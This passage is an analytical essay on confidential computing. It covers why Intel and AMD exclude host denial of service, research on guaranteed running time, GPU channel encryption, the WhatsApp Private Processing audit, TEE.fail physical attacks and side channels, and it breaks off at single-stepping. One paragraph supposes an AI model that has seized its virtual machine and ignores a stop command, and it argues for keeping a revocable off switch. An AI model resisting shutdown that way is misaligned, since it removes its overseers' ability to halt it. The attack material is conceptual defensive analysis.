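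Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wasn't convinced that this ranking holds in general, and wrote that many users have the opposite priorities. He suggested that the Intel developers stop working so hard to justify the exclusion as part of a threat model and just say that the hardware doesn't protect against denial of service by the host.

Reshetova agreed that current hardware can't protect a guest from denial of service by the host, but she called this a design decision that follows from the business model, because cloud providers need to keep control of their infrastructure. She knew of no provider willing to run confidential guests on hardware that left it no way to balance load or enforce resource limits, so there was no demand for such hardware and it didn't exist.

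Tsirkin answered that providers surely need to control how much customers use, but that this is different from needing to be able to attack them. Current hardware can't give providers that control without also letting them deny service. Reshetova saw no reason why hardware makers couldn't separate the two if this became a requirement. However, she thought that in the cloud, controlling resources amounts to being able to deny them when necessary, and that everyone accepts this.

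Bilbao (2023), writing from AMD later that day, said he "wouldn't discard availability guarantees like that at some point". As a client, he would like to have them, and he thought they might be good for business. Nobody replied to him. He and Reshetova later wrote the kernel's documentation on the subject, which explains the exclusion by the host's control over resources.

I think Tsirkin has the stronger argument in principle. A provider that sells a guaranteed four hours on eight processor cores can bill for the time, hold the customer to eight cores and refuse to renew, all without the power to stop the guest before the four hours are up.

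But the provider does lose the freedom to change its mind during those four hours, and it may need to if a cooling fan fails, a security patch is urgent, or the customer turns out to be attacking other people. In these cases, control does mean being able to deny service, as Reshetova says. A provider could charge for giving up that freedom. Cloud companies already sell discounted machines that they may take back at short notice, so they have some idea of what the freedom is worth.

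Reshetova's evidence that nobody wants a guarantee is also limited. She was speaking from her knowledge of providers, who buy the chips, but a guarantee would mainly benefit the providers' customers. Those customers can hardly show demand for a product that nobody sells. Her argument explains well why current hardware lacks a guarantee, but it is a weaker basis for predicting that future hardware will lack one too.

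### The cost of protecting guests from crashes

The exclusion also saves kernel developers work, and much of the thread was about this. Intel had been fuzzing the guest kernel, feeding it large amounts of malformed input to find bugs. Leon Romanovsky, who works on network hardware, objected that the new threat model "invents" bugs that didn't exist before. James Bottomley pointed out that fuzzing mostly finds crashes, and argued that if crashes were out of scope, Intel should send fixes only for bugs that could reveal secrets.

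Christophe de Dinechin similarly argued that it makes no sense to count denial of service as a failure, because the host can cause it so easily, by a crash or otherwise. Reshetova accepted this only for a controlled, safe stop, because an unplanned crash can be one step in a longer attack that lets the host break into the guest, and it is hard to tell in advance which crashes are harmless. She preferred to fix a bug that causes such a crash rather than debate whether anyone could exploit it.

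Theodore Ts'o complained that Intel and other companies wanted to profit from confidential computing and were pushing the costs onto Linux distributors and kernel developers. On 8 February, Kroah-Hartman announced that he would mute the thread until he saw actual code.

De Dinechin's point may help explain why the exclusion has lasted through several generations of hardware. Stopping a guest takes no skill, so if engineers close nine of ten ways to do it, the host uses the tenth and the customer is no better off. Leaks are harder to exploit, and each one that engineers close tends to make an attack more difficult. AMD could therefore improve confidentiality and integrity in stages, from SEV to SEV-ES to SEV-SNP, and sell something useful at each stage. A guarantee of running time has no such useful first stage, because it does little for the customer while the hypervisor can still leave the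 guest waiting.

### Would a provider want to refuse?

Another argument for the exclusion is that providers already have a business reason to run their customers' workloads. If a provider refuses, the customer notices, stops paying and may go elsewhere. Business pressure discourages spying much less, because a customer whose data is copied may never find out and will keep paying. It therefore seems sensible to use hardware to prevent spying rather than refusal.

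This works reasonably well for a complete shutdown by a provider that wants to keep its customers, but less well if the host merely slows the workload down. If a host gives a guest 90% of the processor time that the customer is paying for, a job limited by the processor takes 1/0.9 times as long, or about 11% longer. If the customer pays by the hour, the bill also rises by about 11%, so the provider gains revenue, at least until the customer compares prices.

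Such a slowdown is also much harder to detect than a refusal, because network delays vary, other tenants compete for shared parts of the machine, and guests pause briefly when the provider moves them. On a processor with Secure TSC, a guest can repeat a fixed piece of work and time it with a counter that the host can't alter. That would reveal a slowdown but not its cause, and a customer who has only used one provider may not know what speed to expect.

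The argument also assumes that an outage hurts whoever controls the host. It doesn't hurt an intruder, and someone who has broken into the hypervisor to extort money or harm a competitor may want the outage to be as visible as possible. The incentive argument is therefore weakest against such intruders, yet they are the main reason Reshetova and Bilbao distrust the host.

A partial reply is that the provider still loses money during the outage, so it has a strong reason to find the intruder and restore the service. The outage will usually end, whereas nobody can retrieve stolen data. For a company analysing old sales records, that makes a leak worse than an outage. But a hospital that needs an answer during an operation can't make up for the lost hour later, and would be among the users for whom Tsirkin thought denial of service was worse.

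Commercial pressure may not stop a provider from cutting off a customer when a court or government orders it to. The penalty for refusing the order may far exceed the lost revenue, and the provider has no need to hide what it is doing. Memory encryption helps against a secret order to hand over data, because the provider can't read the guest's private memory. Protecting confidentiality first therefore still makes sense when commercial incentives don't prevent denial of service.

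### The power to halt an AI system

People may also want someone outside an AI workload to be able to stop it, and hardware that guaranteed a model running time could interfere with this. A model that had taken over its own virtual machine might ignore a stop command sent to that machine, while the hypervisor could still end the whole guest. But the power to stop the model could belong to the company deploying it instead of the cloud provider. The company could hold a key that cancels the guarantee, and the hardware could accept that key from outside the guest. Wanting an off switch is a good reason to avoid guarantees that nobody can revoke, but it doesn't require letting the host stop the model at any time.

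## Could hardware guarantee a workload its running time?

Researchers working on drones, cars and industrial controllers have already built prototypes on small devices that guarantee a protected program processor time even after an attacker has taken over the operating system. All of these prototypes move scheduling, the decision about which program runs next, out of untrusted software, whereas on cloud processors the hypervisor makes that decision.

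### Sancus and Aion

Sancus is a research TEE for microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and switches. It protects individual programs, called enclaves, from all other software on the chip. An attacker has two ways to keep an enclave from running. It can take over the operating system's scheduler and never schedule the enclave, or run a program that disables interrupts (the signals that make a processor pause its current task) and never finishes.

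Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2021) designed Aion, an extension that blocks both. The scheduler and the timer sit in their own enclave, which controls all interrupts, according to the code repository, sancus-tee's *sancus-riot*. Programs need short uninterruptible sections to finish delicate operations, so Aion allows them, but a hardware monitor limits how long any program can run without interruption.

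Together, these parts put a ceiling on the wait. Suppose n enclaves take turns of at most Q, a program can hold off the timer's interrupt for at most A, and each switch takes the scheduler at most S. An enclave that has just finished its turn then waits at most

(n − 1)(Q + A) + nS

for the next one. With four enclaves, turns of 10 milliseconds, and 1 millisecond each for A and S, the limit is 37 milliseconds. Aion's real scheduler also handles priorities, so its limits depend on the policy. But if the hardware didn't limit A, the wait would have no limit either. The same would happen if anyone could keep adding enclaves, so somebody has to decide who gets a place.

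The enclave's owner must trust the processor, the compiler and the scheduler, though an enclave can attest the scheduler when the device starts. Alder and colleagues report that enclaves on their prototype start within a predictable time after an event, even when the attacker can run any code on the chip.

The guarantee does not extend beyond the device. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an irrigation system whose sensors and taps communicate over a network that the attacker controls. Aion can guarantee that an enclave handles a message promptly once it arrives, but not that the message arrives. If nothing arrives in time, the enclave can still act on its own, for example by shutting off equipment.

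Scopelliti and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't touch the hardware, which is reasonable for a hacker but not for a cloud provider with physical access to the machines. Their Sancus chips were 16-bit processors running at 8 MHz. Alder (2023), in *Interface Sanitization and Real-Time Scheduling for Enclaved Execution*, calls the approach a first step for lightweight devices.

### Drones on TrustZone

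Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones, divides a chip into a normal world for an ordinary operating system such as Linux and a secure world for a small trusted one. *RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this division to keep control software on time. Chenyang Lu, one of its developers, explains in WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (2022) that such software normally relies on the operating system's scheduler, which an attacker may have taken over.

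RT-TEE puts a trusted scheduler above the operating system. It divides processor time between the two worlds, and each world then divides its share among its own programs. RT-TEE also has a monitor that blocks malicious commands to devices, because running time is of little use to a drone's controller if an attacker can take control of the motors. *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2024) says the hardware has to supply a secure timer to enforce time budgets, isolation of devices and other resources, and a trusted count of physical time.

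An attacker can also slow the processor's clock without changing the schedule. A task that needs 6 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond budget needs 12 at half speed and misses its deadline. In a 2023 demonstration, this attack pushed a drone more than three metres off course and into factory machinery. With RT-TEE, the monitor rejected the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the drone stayed close to its path.

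The trusted software in these designs offers few services because adding a network stack or a file system would make it much larger. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) lets enclaves use those services from Linux without depending on them. An enclave puts a request in a shared queue, keeps working, and checks later for a response. Ringmaster's trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux.

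They tested this on a drone with a Raspberry Pi that steers around obstacles using a laser sensor. A near miss counted as a collision. When the route planner was an ordinary Linux program, killing it made the drone fail the test. When the planner ran in an enclave, they could not cause a collision, even by crashing Linux entirely.

Linux could still refuse to send messages or store files. Habeeb and Chen also exclude physical attacks, and they leave it to other techniques to stop programs from slowing each other down by competing for cache and memory. They write that, despite years of research designs, it is difficult to find a real product that uses TrustZone to ensure availability.

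### A formal model of AMD's processors

Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, examined the same question for AMD's cloud processors. Das works at AMD. The three researchers built a mathematical model of SEV, including the main additions of SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, and used an automated solver to look for sequences of events that violate any of 23 properties. All 14 confidentiality and seven integrity properties held, but one of the two availability properties failed.

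In the model, an execution is a sequence of machine states m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on. For each state m, curr(m) is v if the guest is running and h if the hypervisor is running, and S(m) is the guest's state.

- Host-side liveness: if curr(mᵢ) = v, then there is some j ≥ i with curr(mⱼ) = h. Whenever the guest is running, the hypervisor eventually regains control.
- Guest-side liveness: if curr(mᵢ) = h and the guest is ready to run, then there is some j > i with curr(mⱼ) = v and S(mⱼ) ≠ S(mᵢ). A guest that is ready eventually runs and gets somewhere.

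Host-side liveness holds but guest-side liveness fails, which matches AMD's description of SEV. A single counterexample shows the failure. In it, the guest is ready at some point, but the host runs from then on (curr(m) = h).

The paper describes S as the guest's lifecycle state, such as "running" or "deactivated", but a guest can do useful work for hours without leaving the running state. The formula makes sense only if S includes things like register contents, as it does in an earlier definition. The code printed for host-side liveness also seems to have its test backwards, since it reports a pass when the solver finds no execution that satisfies the property. This is probably a mistake in the listing, and the hardware timer makes the result hard to doubt anyway.

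Weerasena and colleagues conclude that no TEE based on virtual machines can guarantee guest-side liveness with an untrusted hypervisor, because the hypervisor controls scheduling. That leaves open a design in which another component does the scheduling. Guest-side and hypervisor-side liveness don't conflict, since an execution that keeps alternating between guest and hypervisor satisfies both. Cloud chips already contain trusted components, such as Intel's TDX Module and AMD's security coprocessor, and a designer could presumably have one of them enforce a schedule. The trusted computing base would grow, and a bug in the scheduler could stop guests that the hypervisor wanted to run.

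Even if guest-side liveness held, it would not guarantee a paying customer the amount of running time they need by the date they need it. A guest that executed only one instruction a year would still satisfy the liveness property.

### One reserved hour

Imagine a cloud chip with such a trusted scheduler. A tenant reserves eight cores and one GPU for an hour, and the chip signs a statement of the terms. For the next 60 minutes, the hypervisor can't run anything else on those cores, take back the guest's memory, detach the GPU or lower the clock speed. The host can still withhold a good deal:

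- **The first launch.** The chip can only enforce a reservation that it has received. The host carries the tenant's request and loads the guest, so it can drop the request or reply that the machine is full.
- **Network.** The guest runs, but no prompts reach it and no answers leave.
- **Storage.** If the host doesn't supply the encrypted model, the guest has eight cores and a GPU with nothing to compute. A guest that has already loaded the model can carry on, but it can't save its work.
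- **Power.** A battery can keep a sensor going, but a GPU server needs the building's supply, and the provider controls that.
- **Cooling.** If the provider turns off the cooling, the chip has to slow down or stop before it damages itself. No reservation can safely override this.

Other tenants could also slow the guest down by saturating the memory bandwidth that all the cores share, so the chip would have to reserve some of it for the guest.

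The reservation would at least stop the host from quietly delivering 90% of a core that the tenant has paid for in full.

Reserving cores for a workload takes up a smaller share of a larger machine. Habeeb and Chen note that giving an isolated program a whole core often uses up 25–50% of the processing power of a small embedded chip. On a 64-core server, eight reserved cores are 12.5% of the total, and the tenant pays for them. Losing flexibility is a bigger drawback for the provider than losing this capacity, for the commercial reasons already discussed.

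Suppose a server has eight GPUs, each reserved by a different tenant for an hour, and the reservations end 7.5 minutes apart. The provider learns of an urgent security patch that needs a restart, so it stops accepting reservations and waits. The first GPU becomes free after 7.5 minutes and stands idle for 52.5, the next stands idle for 45, and so on. By the time the last tenant finishes, the server has lost 3.5 GPU-hours and has run for an hour without the patch. The provider could price the idle time fairly easily, but the unpatched hour is harder to price because the flaw might let one tenant attack another.

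### Execution and delivery

Even if the host honours the whole reservation, the tenant may get nothing from it, because the chip guarantees only that the workload runs, not that its output is delivered. In an hour's reservation, a hospital's guest could finish summarising a patient's notes in the first minute and spend the other 59 trying to send the summary through a network that drops every packet. When the hour ends, the host shuts the guest down and the summary is lost.

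On a drone, guaranteeing the planner its running time almost guarantees that its result will be used. The protected planner in Habeeb and Chen's test has its own serial connection to the autopilot, which Linux can't access, so the attacker can't block a new course once the planner has computed it. An irrigation controller with its own tap is in a similar position. A cloud customer, however, receives results over a network that begins with the provider's equipment. Even if the guest had a network card reserved for it, the provider could still block its traffic at the next switch.

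The fallback that Scopelliti and colleagues suggest doesn't suit language models well either. An irrigation controller that receives no messages can usefully close the tap, but a language model in the same position has no equipment to make safe, and its user still has no answer.

### Evidence of refusal

If hardware can't guarantee delivery, it might at least produce evidence that the host refused service, which a customer could take to a court or an insurer. This is also difficult, because attestation and signatures are evidence of things that happened, not of things that didn't. Scopelliti and colleagues say of their own system that a valid message proves that a real event caused it, but "nothing can be claimed otherwise".

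A client that gets no answer sees the same silence whether the host refused, the machine broke or the network lost the message. In terms of probability,

P(refusal | silence) / P(fault | silence) = P(refusal) / P(fault) × P(silence | refusal) / P(silence | fault).

If we count only faults that prevent an answer, a fault and a refusal are both certain to produce silence, so the last fraction is 1 and the client learns nothing about which one occurred. If faults lose one request in 1,000 and the host refuses one in 100,000, a given silence is still 100 times as likely to be a fault as a refusal. A host that rarely refuses can therefore pass its refusals off as faults. It can also send an error message falsely reporting a broken GPU, which the client has no way to inspect.

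The guest could keep a signed log of how long it ran and how long it waited. This requires a clock that the host can't falsify, and Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) treat measuring time inside an untrusted environment as a separate security problem. But the host also has to deliver the log, and a guest that never runs again can't sign one. The log is therefore most useful against a host that denies the guest processor time for a while and then lets it resume.

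Signed receipts would help more. If the provider's system signs a receipt for each request, promising an answer within ten seconds, the client can later show the receipt and ask for the answer. This could show that the provider broke its promise, but not whether the cause was malice or a fault. However, a host that intends to refuse a request can decline to sign, which leaves the client without a receipt. An independent relay could confirm that it handed the request to the provider's network, which would rule out a fault on the client's side but not one inside the data centre.

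The provider has a similar problem with dishonest customers. A customer who wants a refund could receive the summary and then deny having received it. So the provider would want a signed receipt, but the customer could withhold it.

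## Which attacks by the host remain in scope, and what stops them?

Confidential computing designs must withstand a host that tries to read a customer's workload, change it, or run something else under its name, although the hardware makers don't promise that the host will keep the workload running. In Reshetova and Bilbao's threat list for the Linux kernel, the host may tamper with the guest's start-up files, data moving between the guest and its devices, and any input the guest's kernel accepts from outside.

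| Attack by the host | Main defence | What happens when the defence works |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guest's memory | Encryption with a key the host cannot obtain | The work continues |
| Alter, replay or remap memory | Page ownership and page validation | The guest gets an exception and may stop |
| Start altered software | Measurement and attestation | The customer withholds data and keys |
| Run old firmware with known flaws | Signing keys tied to the firmware version | The customer rejects the machine |
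| Tamper with traffic to the GPU | Authenticated encryption with message counters | The transfer fails with an error |
| Send bad input to the guest's kernel | Checks in the guest's own code | The guest rejects the input or stops |
| Attach a fake device | A list of permitted devices, and device attestation | The guest ignores the device or refuses to use it |

### Reading and changing memory

SEV gives each guest its own encryption key. According to AMD, a hardware random number generator creates the key, and the chip keeps it in registers that software cannot read. The hypervisor can still read the guest's memory, but it gets only encrypted data (ciphertext). The ciphertext depends on the address as well as the data, so the hypervisor can't find copies of the same data at different addresses by looking for matches. But writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext,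 and the physical attacks described below exploit this.

Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from writing to the guest's memory. It could overwrite a page with junk, or save a page's ciphertext and put it back later. If the page records whether a user is logged in, the old copy could log that user back in. AMD lists two more attacks, which change which physical memory a guest uses. In aliasing, the hypervisor makes two of the guest's pages share one physical page, so writing to one changes the other. In remapping, it switches a guest page from one physical page to another, and the guest may then find only part of what it wrote.

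SEV-SNP blocks these attacks with a reverse map table. The table has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that guests may use, or about 16.8 million entries for a guest with 64 gigabytes. Each entry records who owns the page and where it belongs in the guest's memory. The processor checks the table before it allows a write or lets a guest read its own private memory. Only the owner can write to a page, so the host cannot overwrite a guest's page with junk or an old copy. Each entry holds only one guest address, so the host cannot alias two guest addresses to the same page.

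Stopping remapping requires both the processor and the guest. Every entry has a "validated" mark that the processor clears when the hypervisor assigns the page to a guest. Only the guest can set the mark, and it should do so only once for each of its addresses. Suppose the guest has validated address A, stored at physical page X. The hypervisor then assigns another page, Y, to the guest at the same address and changes the address translation to point there. On the guest's next access, the processor raises an exception because Y's entry isn't marked as validated. If the guest keeps track of the addresses it has validated, it can detect the remapping and shut itself down. A guest that validated Y instead would lose the protection.

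Hypervisors sometimes have a legitimate reason to move a guest's page to disk. AMD's security coprocessor then records the page's guest address and an authentication tag, and it checks both before letting the page back into memory.

Intel's TDX Module does the equivalent job. It tracks which guest owns each page of physical memory and controls the address translation for private memory, so the hypervisor can add or remove a page only through the module. If the hypervisor adds a page while the guest is running, the guest must accept it before use, much as an AMD guest validates one.

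### Altered software and old firmware

Measurement and attestation expose a host that starts a guest with an altered kernel. AMD's measurement covers each page's contents, position and type. If it covered only the contents, a host might be able to rearrange genuine pages into a program that behaves differently.

The customer can also supply a signed identity block containing the expected measurement. The security coprocessor will attach it only to a guest whose measurement matches. A running guest can request an attestation report at any time and have the coprocessor include a fingerprint of the guest's public key. The customer then knows that whoever holds the matching private key is the attested guest, or has stolen the key from it.

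The report must also reveal old firmware, since a host could install a version with a known flaw. AMD's chips derive the key that signs the report from a secret inside the chip and the version numbers of the trusted firmware. Firmware can calculate the keys for older versions but not for newer ones. If version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7, an attacker who has taken over version 7 can write "version 8" in the report but has to sign it with an older key. AMD's certificate for that key lists the version the key belongs to, so a customer who compares the certificate with the report will notice the mismatch.

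### Three messages to a GPU

Traffic between the guest and its GPU passes through memory that the host controls. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's encryption combines the key with a value that changes for every message. The sender and the receiver each keep their own count of messages. The receiver decrypts with its own count and ignores any count supplied by the sender or the host.

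Suppose the GPU has accepted every message up to number 40, and the host is holding encrypted messages 41, 42 and 43.

- **Reading.** The host copies all three and gets ciphertext, along with the messages' sizes and timing. Even if 41 and 43 contain the same words, they look different because their counts differ.
- **Altering.** The host delivers 41 and then changes one bit of 42. The GPU calculates the authentication tag for what it received, finds that it doesn't match, and reports an error.
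- **Replaying.** The host delivers 41 twice. The GPU's count has moved on to 42 by the time the second copy arrives, so the tag that was valid a moment ago now fails.
- **Reordering.** The host delivers 41 and then 43. The GPU tries to decrypt 43 as if it were 42, and this fails too.
- **Withholding.** If the host drops 42 and delivers 43, the GPU sees the same failure as in the reordering. If the host drops 42 and sends nothing more, the GPU has nothing to check.

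In the last case, the GPU can't distinguish a dropped message from a pause by the guest. The guest has slightly more information, because the GPU sends back encrypted signals when it finishes a piece of work. The host can't forge these signals, so the guest won't treat message 42 as delivered if it was dropped.

Each detected attempt at tampering ends in an error, so the host can't change the answer but may keep the customer from getting one. The host could already do that by withholding messages, but now altering a single bit is also enough to interrupt the work.

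The counters can also stop a workload without any attacker. This type of encryption is safe only if the sender never uses the same key and count for two different messages. If the sender repeats a pair, an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption and see how the messages differ. A sender that runs out of unused counts must therefore change the key or stop.

In the release notes for its first general H100 release, NVIDIA (2024) listed as a known issue that transfers would fail once the values ran out. The application would then crash, and the customer would have to restart the virtual machine. The software could not replace keys during operation, so customers who wanted new ones had to end the virtual machine and launch another.

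The notes describe a 96-bit value. Going through all 2⁹⁶ values at a billion messages a second would take about 2.5 trillion years, so the usable range must have been much smaller, perhaps because some of the bits identify the channel. If only 32 bits counted messages, a program sending 100,000 a second would run out of values in about 12 hours.

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur reported that NVIDIA's software replaces the key automatically and lets users adjust when it does so. This preserves both confidentiality and availability, whereas the crash had protected only confidentiality. NVIDIA could fix the crash because it wrote the software at both ends of the channel, but it doesn't control a host that drops messages.

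### The H100 experiments

The message example shows how the protection should work. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested how much real traffic receives it. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passes between a guest and an H100, and identified six data paths.

| Data path | What they found | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Control commands | Contents encrypted, bookkeeping readable | The host can follow activity and perhaps change the order of commands |
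| Memory transfers by the GPU's control processor | Large transfers take longer | The host may infer their size |
| Reports of memory faults | Reports encrypted, a pointer to the newest one visible | Low risk, because faults are rare |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Queue pointers of the set-up channel unprotected | The host might direct the GPU to other commands, but the GPU checks their signatures |
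| Wiping of GPU memory | Commands signed but readable, completion signals unprotected | The host can watch the wiping and tamper with the signals |
| CUDA, which runs customers' programs | Key requests visible, the rest closed-source | Unknown |

The control commands sit in two queues in shared memory, and an address table of 129 entries lists the queues' locations. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can search the machine's memory for a page that begins with its own address, then follow the table to both queues. The header of each queue element is readable, and if it shows that a command takes up more than one slot, an observer can infer the command's type with high accuracy.

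The host can also change the pointers that mark which element each side reads next. Gu and colleagues warn that this could reorder, repeat or skip commands and so partly undermine the integrity of the execution, but they don't demonstrate a wrong result. If the command channel counts messages as NVIDIA describes, a repeated or skipped command should fail its check, as message 43 did when it arrived too early, and the host would only cause another error.

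Memory wiping seems more worrying. The GPU erases memory pages before reuse and then signals to the driver that it has finished. This signal is unprotected, which may be because the processor inside the GPU that does the erasing can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. If a host could forge the signal convincingly, the driver might reuse memory that still holds old data. Gu and colleagues show that the signal is exposed, but they don't recover any data this way.

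The biggest gap in the researchers' analysis is CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, because it carries the prompts and the model itself. They could see the CUDA software requesting encryption keys but could only speculate about how it uses them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data and hiding the differences in timing. Their tests covered one H100 per guest, so they don't show how well Blackwell's newer link encryption performs.

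### Hostile input and fake devices

Memory encryption doesn't protect a guest that requests data from the host and accepts a false value. Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish malformed input, which the kernel's code may mishandle, from well-formed input with a harmful value. Examples of the second kind include a false time of day and a predictable number supplied to the guest's random number generator. The host can also interrupt the guest, and SEV-SNP has optional modes that restrict how it does so.

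AMD gives the example of an operating system looking up how much memory it needs to save the processor's registers. On a virtual machine, the hypervisor usually supplies this number. If it is too small, the guest reserves too little memory and the processor writes past the end of it. The guest can have AMD's security coprocessor check the hypervisor's values for this kind of error. Many other false values for the processor's features only make the guest fail, and AMD regards those as denial of service.

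The host can send hostile input through fake devices, because the kernel runs a driver for each device it finds and the driver accepts data from that device. To limit this, developers can remove unnecessary drivers and give the kernel a list of permitted devices, as Intel's developers have done for TDX guests. A fake GPU should fail attestation because it has no identity key from NVIDIA, but this helps only if someone checks the attestation, as WhatsApp's service showed.

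### The Trail of Bits audit

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch, separately from NCC Group. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of six consultants in February 2025. The consultants had access to the source code and the machines, and they tested guests with modified hypervisors and malformed input. Their threat model included attacks by Meta's own employees.

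They made 28 findings and rated eight high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Two of the high-severity flaws arose because the host could supply input that the measurement didn't cover.

The first was in a configuration file that Meta's guests read from a disk image provided by the host. The file could set environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. One of these makes a program load additional code. A malicious insider could have used it to run code inside the guest and copy users' messages while the attestation still looked valid. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and allows only harmless characters in the rest.

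The second was in the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have added a table for a fake device, and the guest would have given that device access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables' signatures, and any tampering now changes the measurement.

Two more flaws were in how the WhatsApp app checked the attestation. The app didn't compare the firmware version stated in the report with AMD's certificate, so compromised version 7 firmware could have been reported as version 8. The report also contained nothing specific to the current connection, so an attacker who broke into one guest once could have copied its key and report, then impersonated the service indefinitely from an ordinary computer. Meta fixed the first flaw by checking the certificate, and the second by requiring each report to include a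 random value that the app chose for that connection.

The consultants also found that the machines running the language models didn't verify the GPU's attestation. They rated this flaw high severity too, and Meta fixed it.

Meta said it wanted the system to fail closed, but some of the code did not. The program that coordinates requests had a switch for turning off the language model. When the model was turned off, one function sent an error message but then passed the user's request to the model anyway, because the code lacked an instruction to stop. Hess and colleagues treated this as a code quality issue, and it may never have harmed anyone, but it shows that a program can report an error without failing closed. In a similar, low-severity finding, the check on private files such as model weights could fail without anyone noticing. Meta fixed that check.

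The consultants also used a program that searches a kernel's source code for places where it accepts data from the host. The program flagged a driver for a network switch that Meta's guests had no obvious reason to use. A hypervisor could have emulated the switch to reach the driver's code. The consultants advised Meta to disable the driver and check for others.

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings and left eight open, all of low or informational severity. It partly resolved the other four, two of which were high-severity. Outsiders still can't rebuild the guest's software from public source code to confirm what it does, and the app can't yet verify cryptographically that a chip belongs to Meta.

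Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that these were gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in TEEs. That seems fair, since none of the main findings required breaking AMD's encryption or its page-ownership table. But it is only partly reassuring for customers, because every service has to write its own start-up code and attestation checks, which can be flawed even when the hardware is sound. The firm adds that Meta could have caught many of the problems by testing what happens when a component misbehaves.

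The repairs also make the service refuse connections in more cases. The app's source code now sets a minimum firmware version. When AMD discloses a flaw and Meta raises the minimum, phones with the updated app will reject every machine that still runs the old firmware, even if nobody has attacked it.

### Physical attacks

The provider's staff can also open the machines. According to AMD's 2020 paper, SEV-SNP protects against someone who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere. AMD excluded attacks on the memory bus (the wires between processor and memory) while a guest is running, on the grounds that they are very complex and need considerable local access and resources.

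That reason became weaker in 2025. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three attacks that use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. The first two, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked against SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, on an older generation of Intel servers with DDR4 memory. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published the third, TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that their device used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $1,000.

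TEE.fail works because the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores one of only 16 possible values at an address, the attacker will see only 16 different ciphertexts there. An attacker who works out which value each ciphertext stands for can read later values without the encryption key. If those values come from a calculation with a secret key, the attacker may be able to reconstruct that secret key.

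Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, stops the hypervisor from seeing a guest's ciphertext, but it doesn't stop the interposer from reading the ciphertext directly from the wires. According to The Hacker News, the researchers extracted keys from SEV-SNP with this feature turned on, and from TDX. In some cases they obtained the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines.

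With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a report for any software running anywhere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, although the interposer isn't attached to them. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker can use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without TEE protection while the customer believes they are protected.

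None of this changed the processor makers' position. After TEE.fail, Intel said that it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. A month earlier, AMD had said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for another attack that requires access to the motherboard, because the attack was outside its published threat model. According to the forum post, AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail, and Intel can't fix its memory encryption with a microcode update.

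NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with the attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and say that interposers on the memory bus should not be able to leak data or code. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. The device used in this attack sits on a memory bus and costs less than $1,000, so it doesn't seem sophisticated. But the memory it targets belongs to the Intel or AMD processor, so NVIDIA's goal depends on two companies that don't share it.

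Intel and AMD are at least consistent in excluding this attack. An intruder who has only broken in over the network cannot carry it out, because someone has to open a server and fit the device without being caught. The exclusion matters most to customers who distrust the provider or its technicians. For them, it is more serious than the exclusion of denial of service, because a stolen key can go unnoticed.

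The attacker doesn't need access to the provider's building if the customer accepts any genuine chip. The WhatsApp audit found this problem and listed it as partly resolved. Keys that researchers had extracted from older AMD processors were freely available online, AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, and the app didn't check who owned the chip it connected to. An insider at Meta could have used such a key to intercept messages without touching a production server. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which outsiders can check for chips that shouldn't be listed.

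Hess and colleagues recommend going further, with locked enclosures and numbered seals that reveal tampering. Meta would give each approved machine a certificate tied to its chip, and the machine would keep the certificate's private key only in working memory. Opening the enclosure would cut the power and destroy the key. This would make an interposer much harder to install, but anyone who could open the enclosure could put the machine out of service until Meta had investigated and approved it again.

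They also suggest that these certificates expire after about 24 hours, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. If the system that issues the certificates failed for more than a day, phones would reject every machine in the service.

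## Can pausing or starving a workload expose or corrupt its data?

A host can learn a lot about an encrypted workload by pausing it briefly thousands of times, because the host chooses when each pause happens and can see how far the workload got in between. A single long pause reveals almost nothing. The host can deny service through its control of interrupts, memory, cache and the clock, and it can also use each of these to observe or disturb the workload. Customers who can tolerate outages therefore still have to worry about these controls.

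Most of the attacks use side channels, which are ways of learning a secret from how a computer behaves, such as how long a calculation takes or which memory it touches. Intel and AMD exclude both denial of service by the host and most side channels from their threat models, and they expect software developers to deal with the side channels. For the Linux kernel, Reshetova and Bilbao instead count side channels as part of the surface that the host can attack.

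### Single-stepping

Normally, a guest runs millions of instructions between two interrupts from the hypervisor. In single-stepping, the hypervisor times its interrupts so precisely that the guest executes only one instruction between them.

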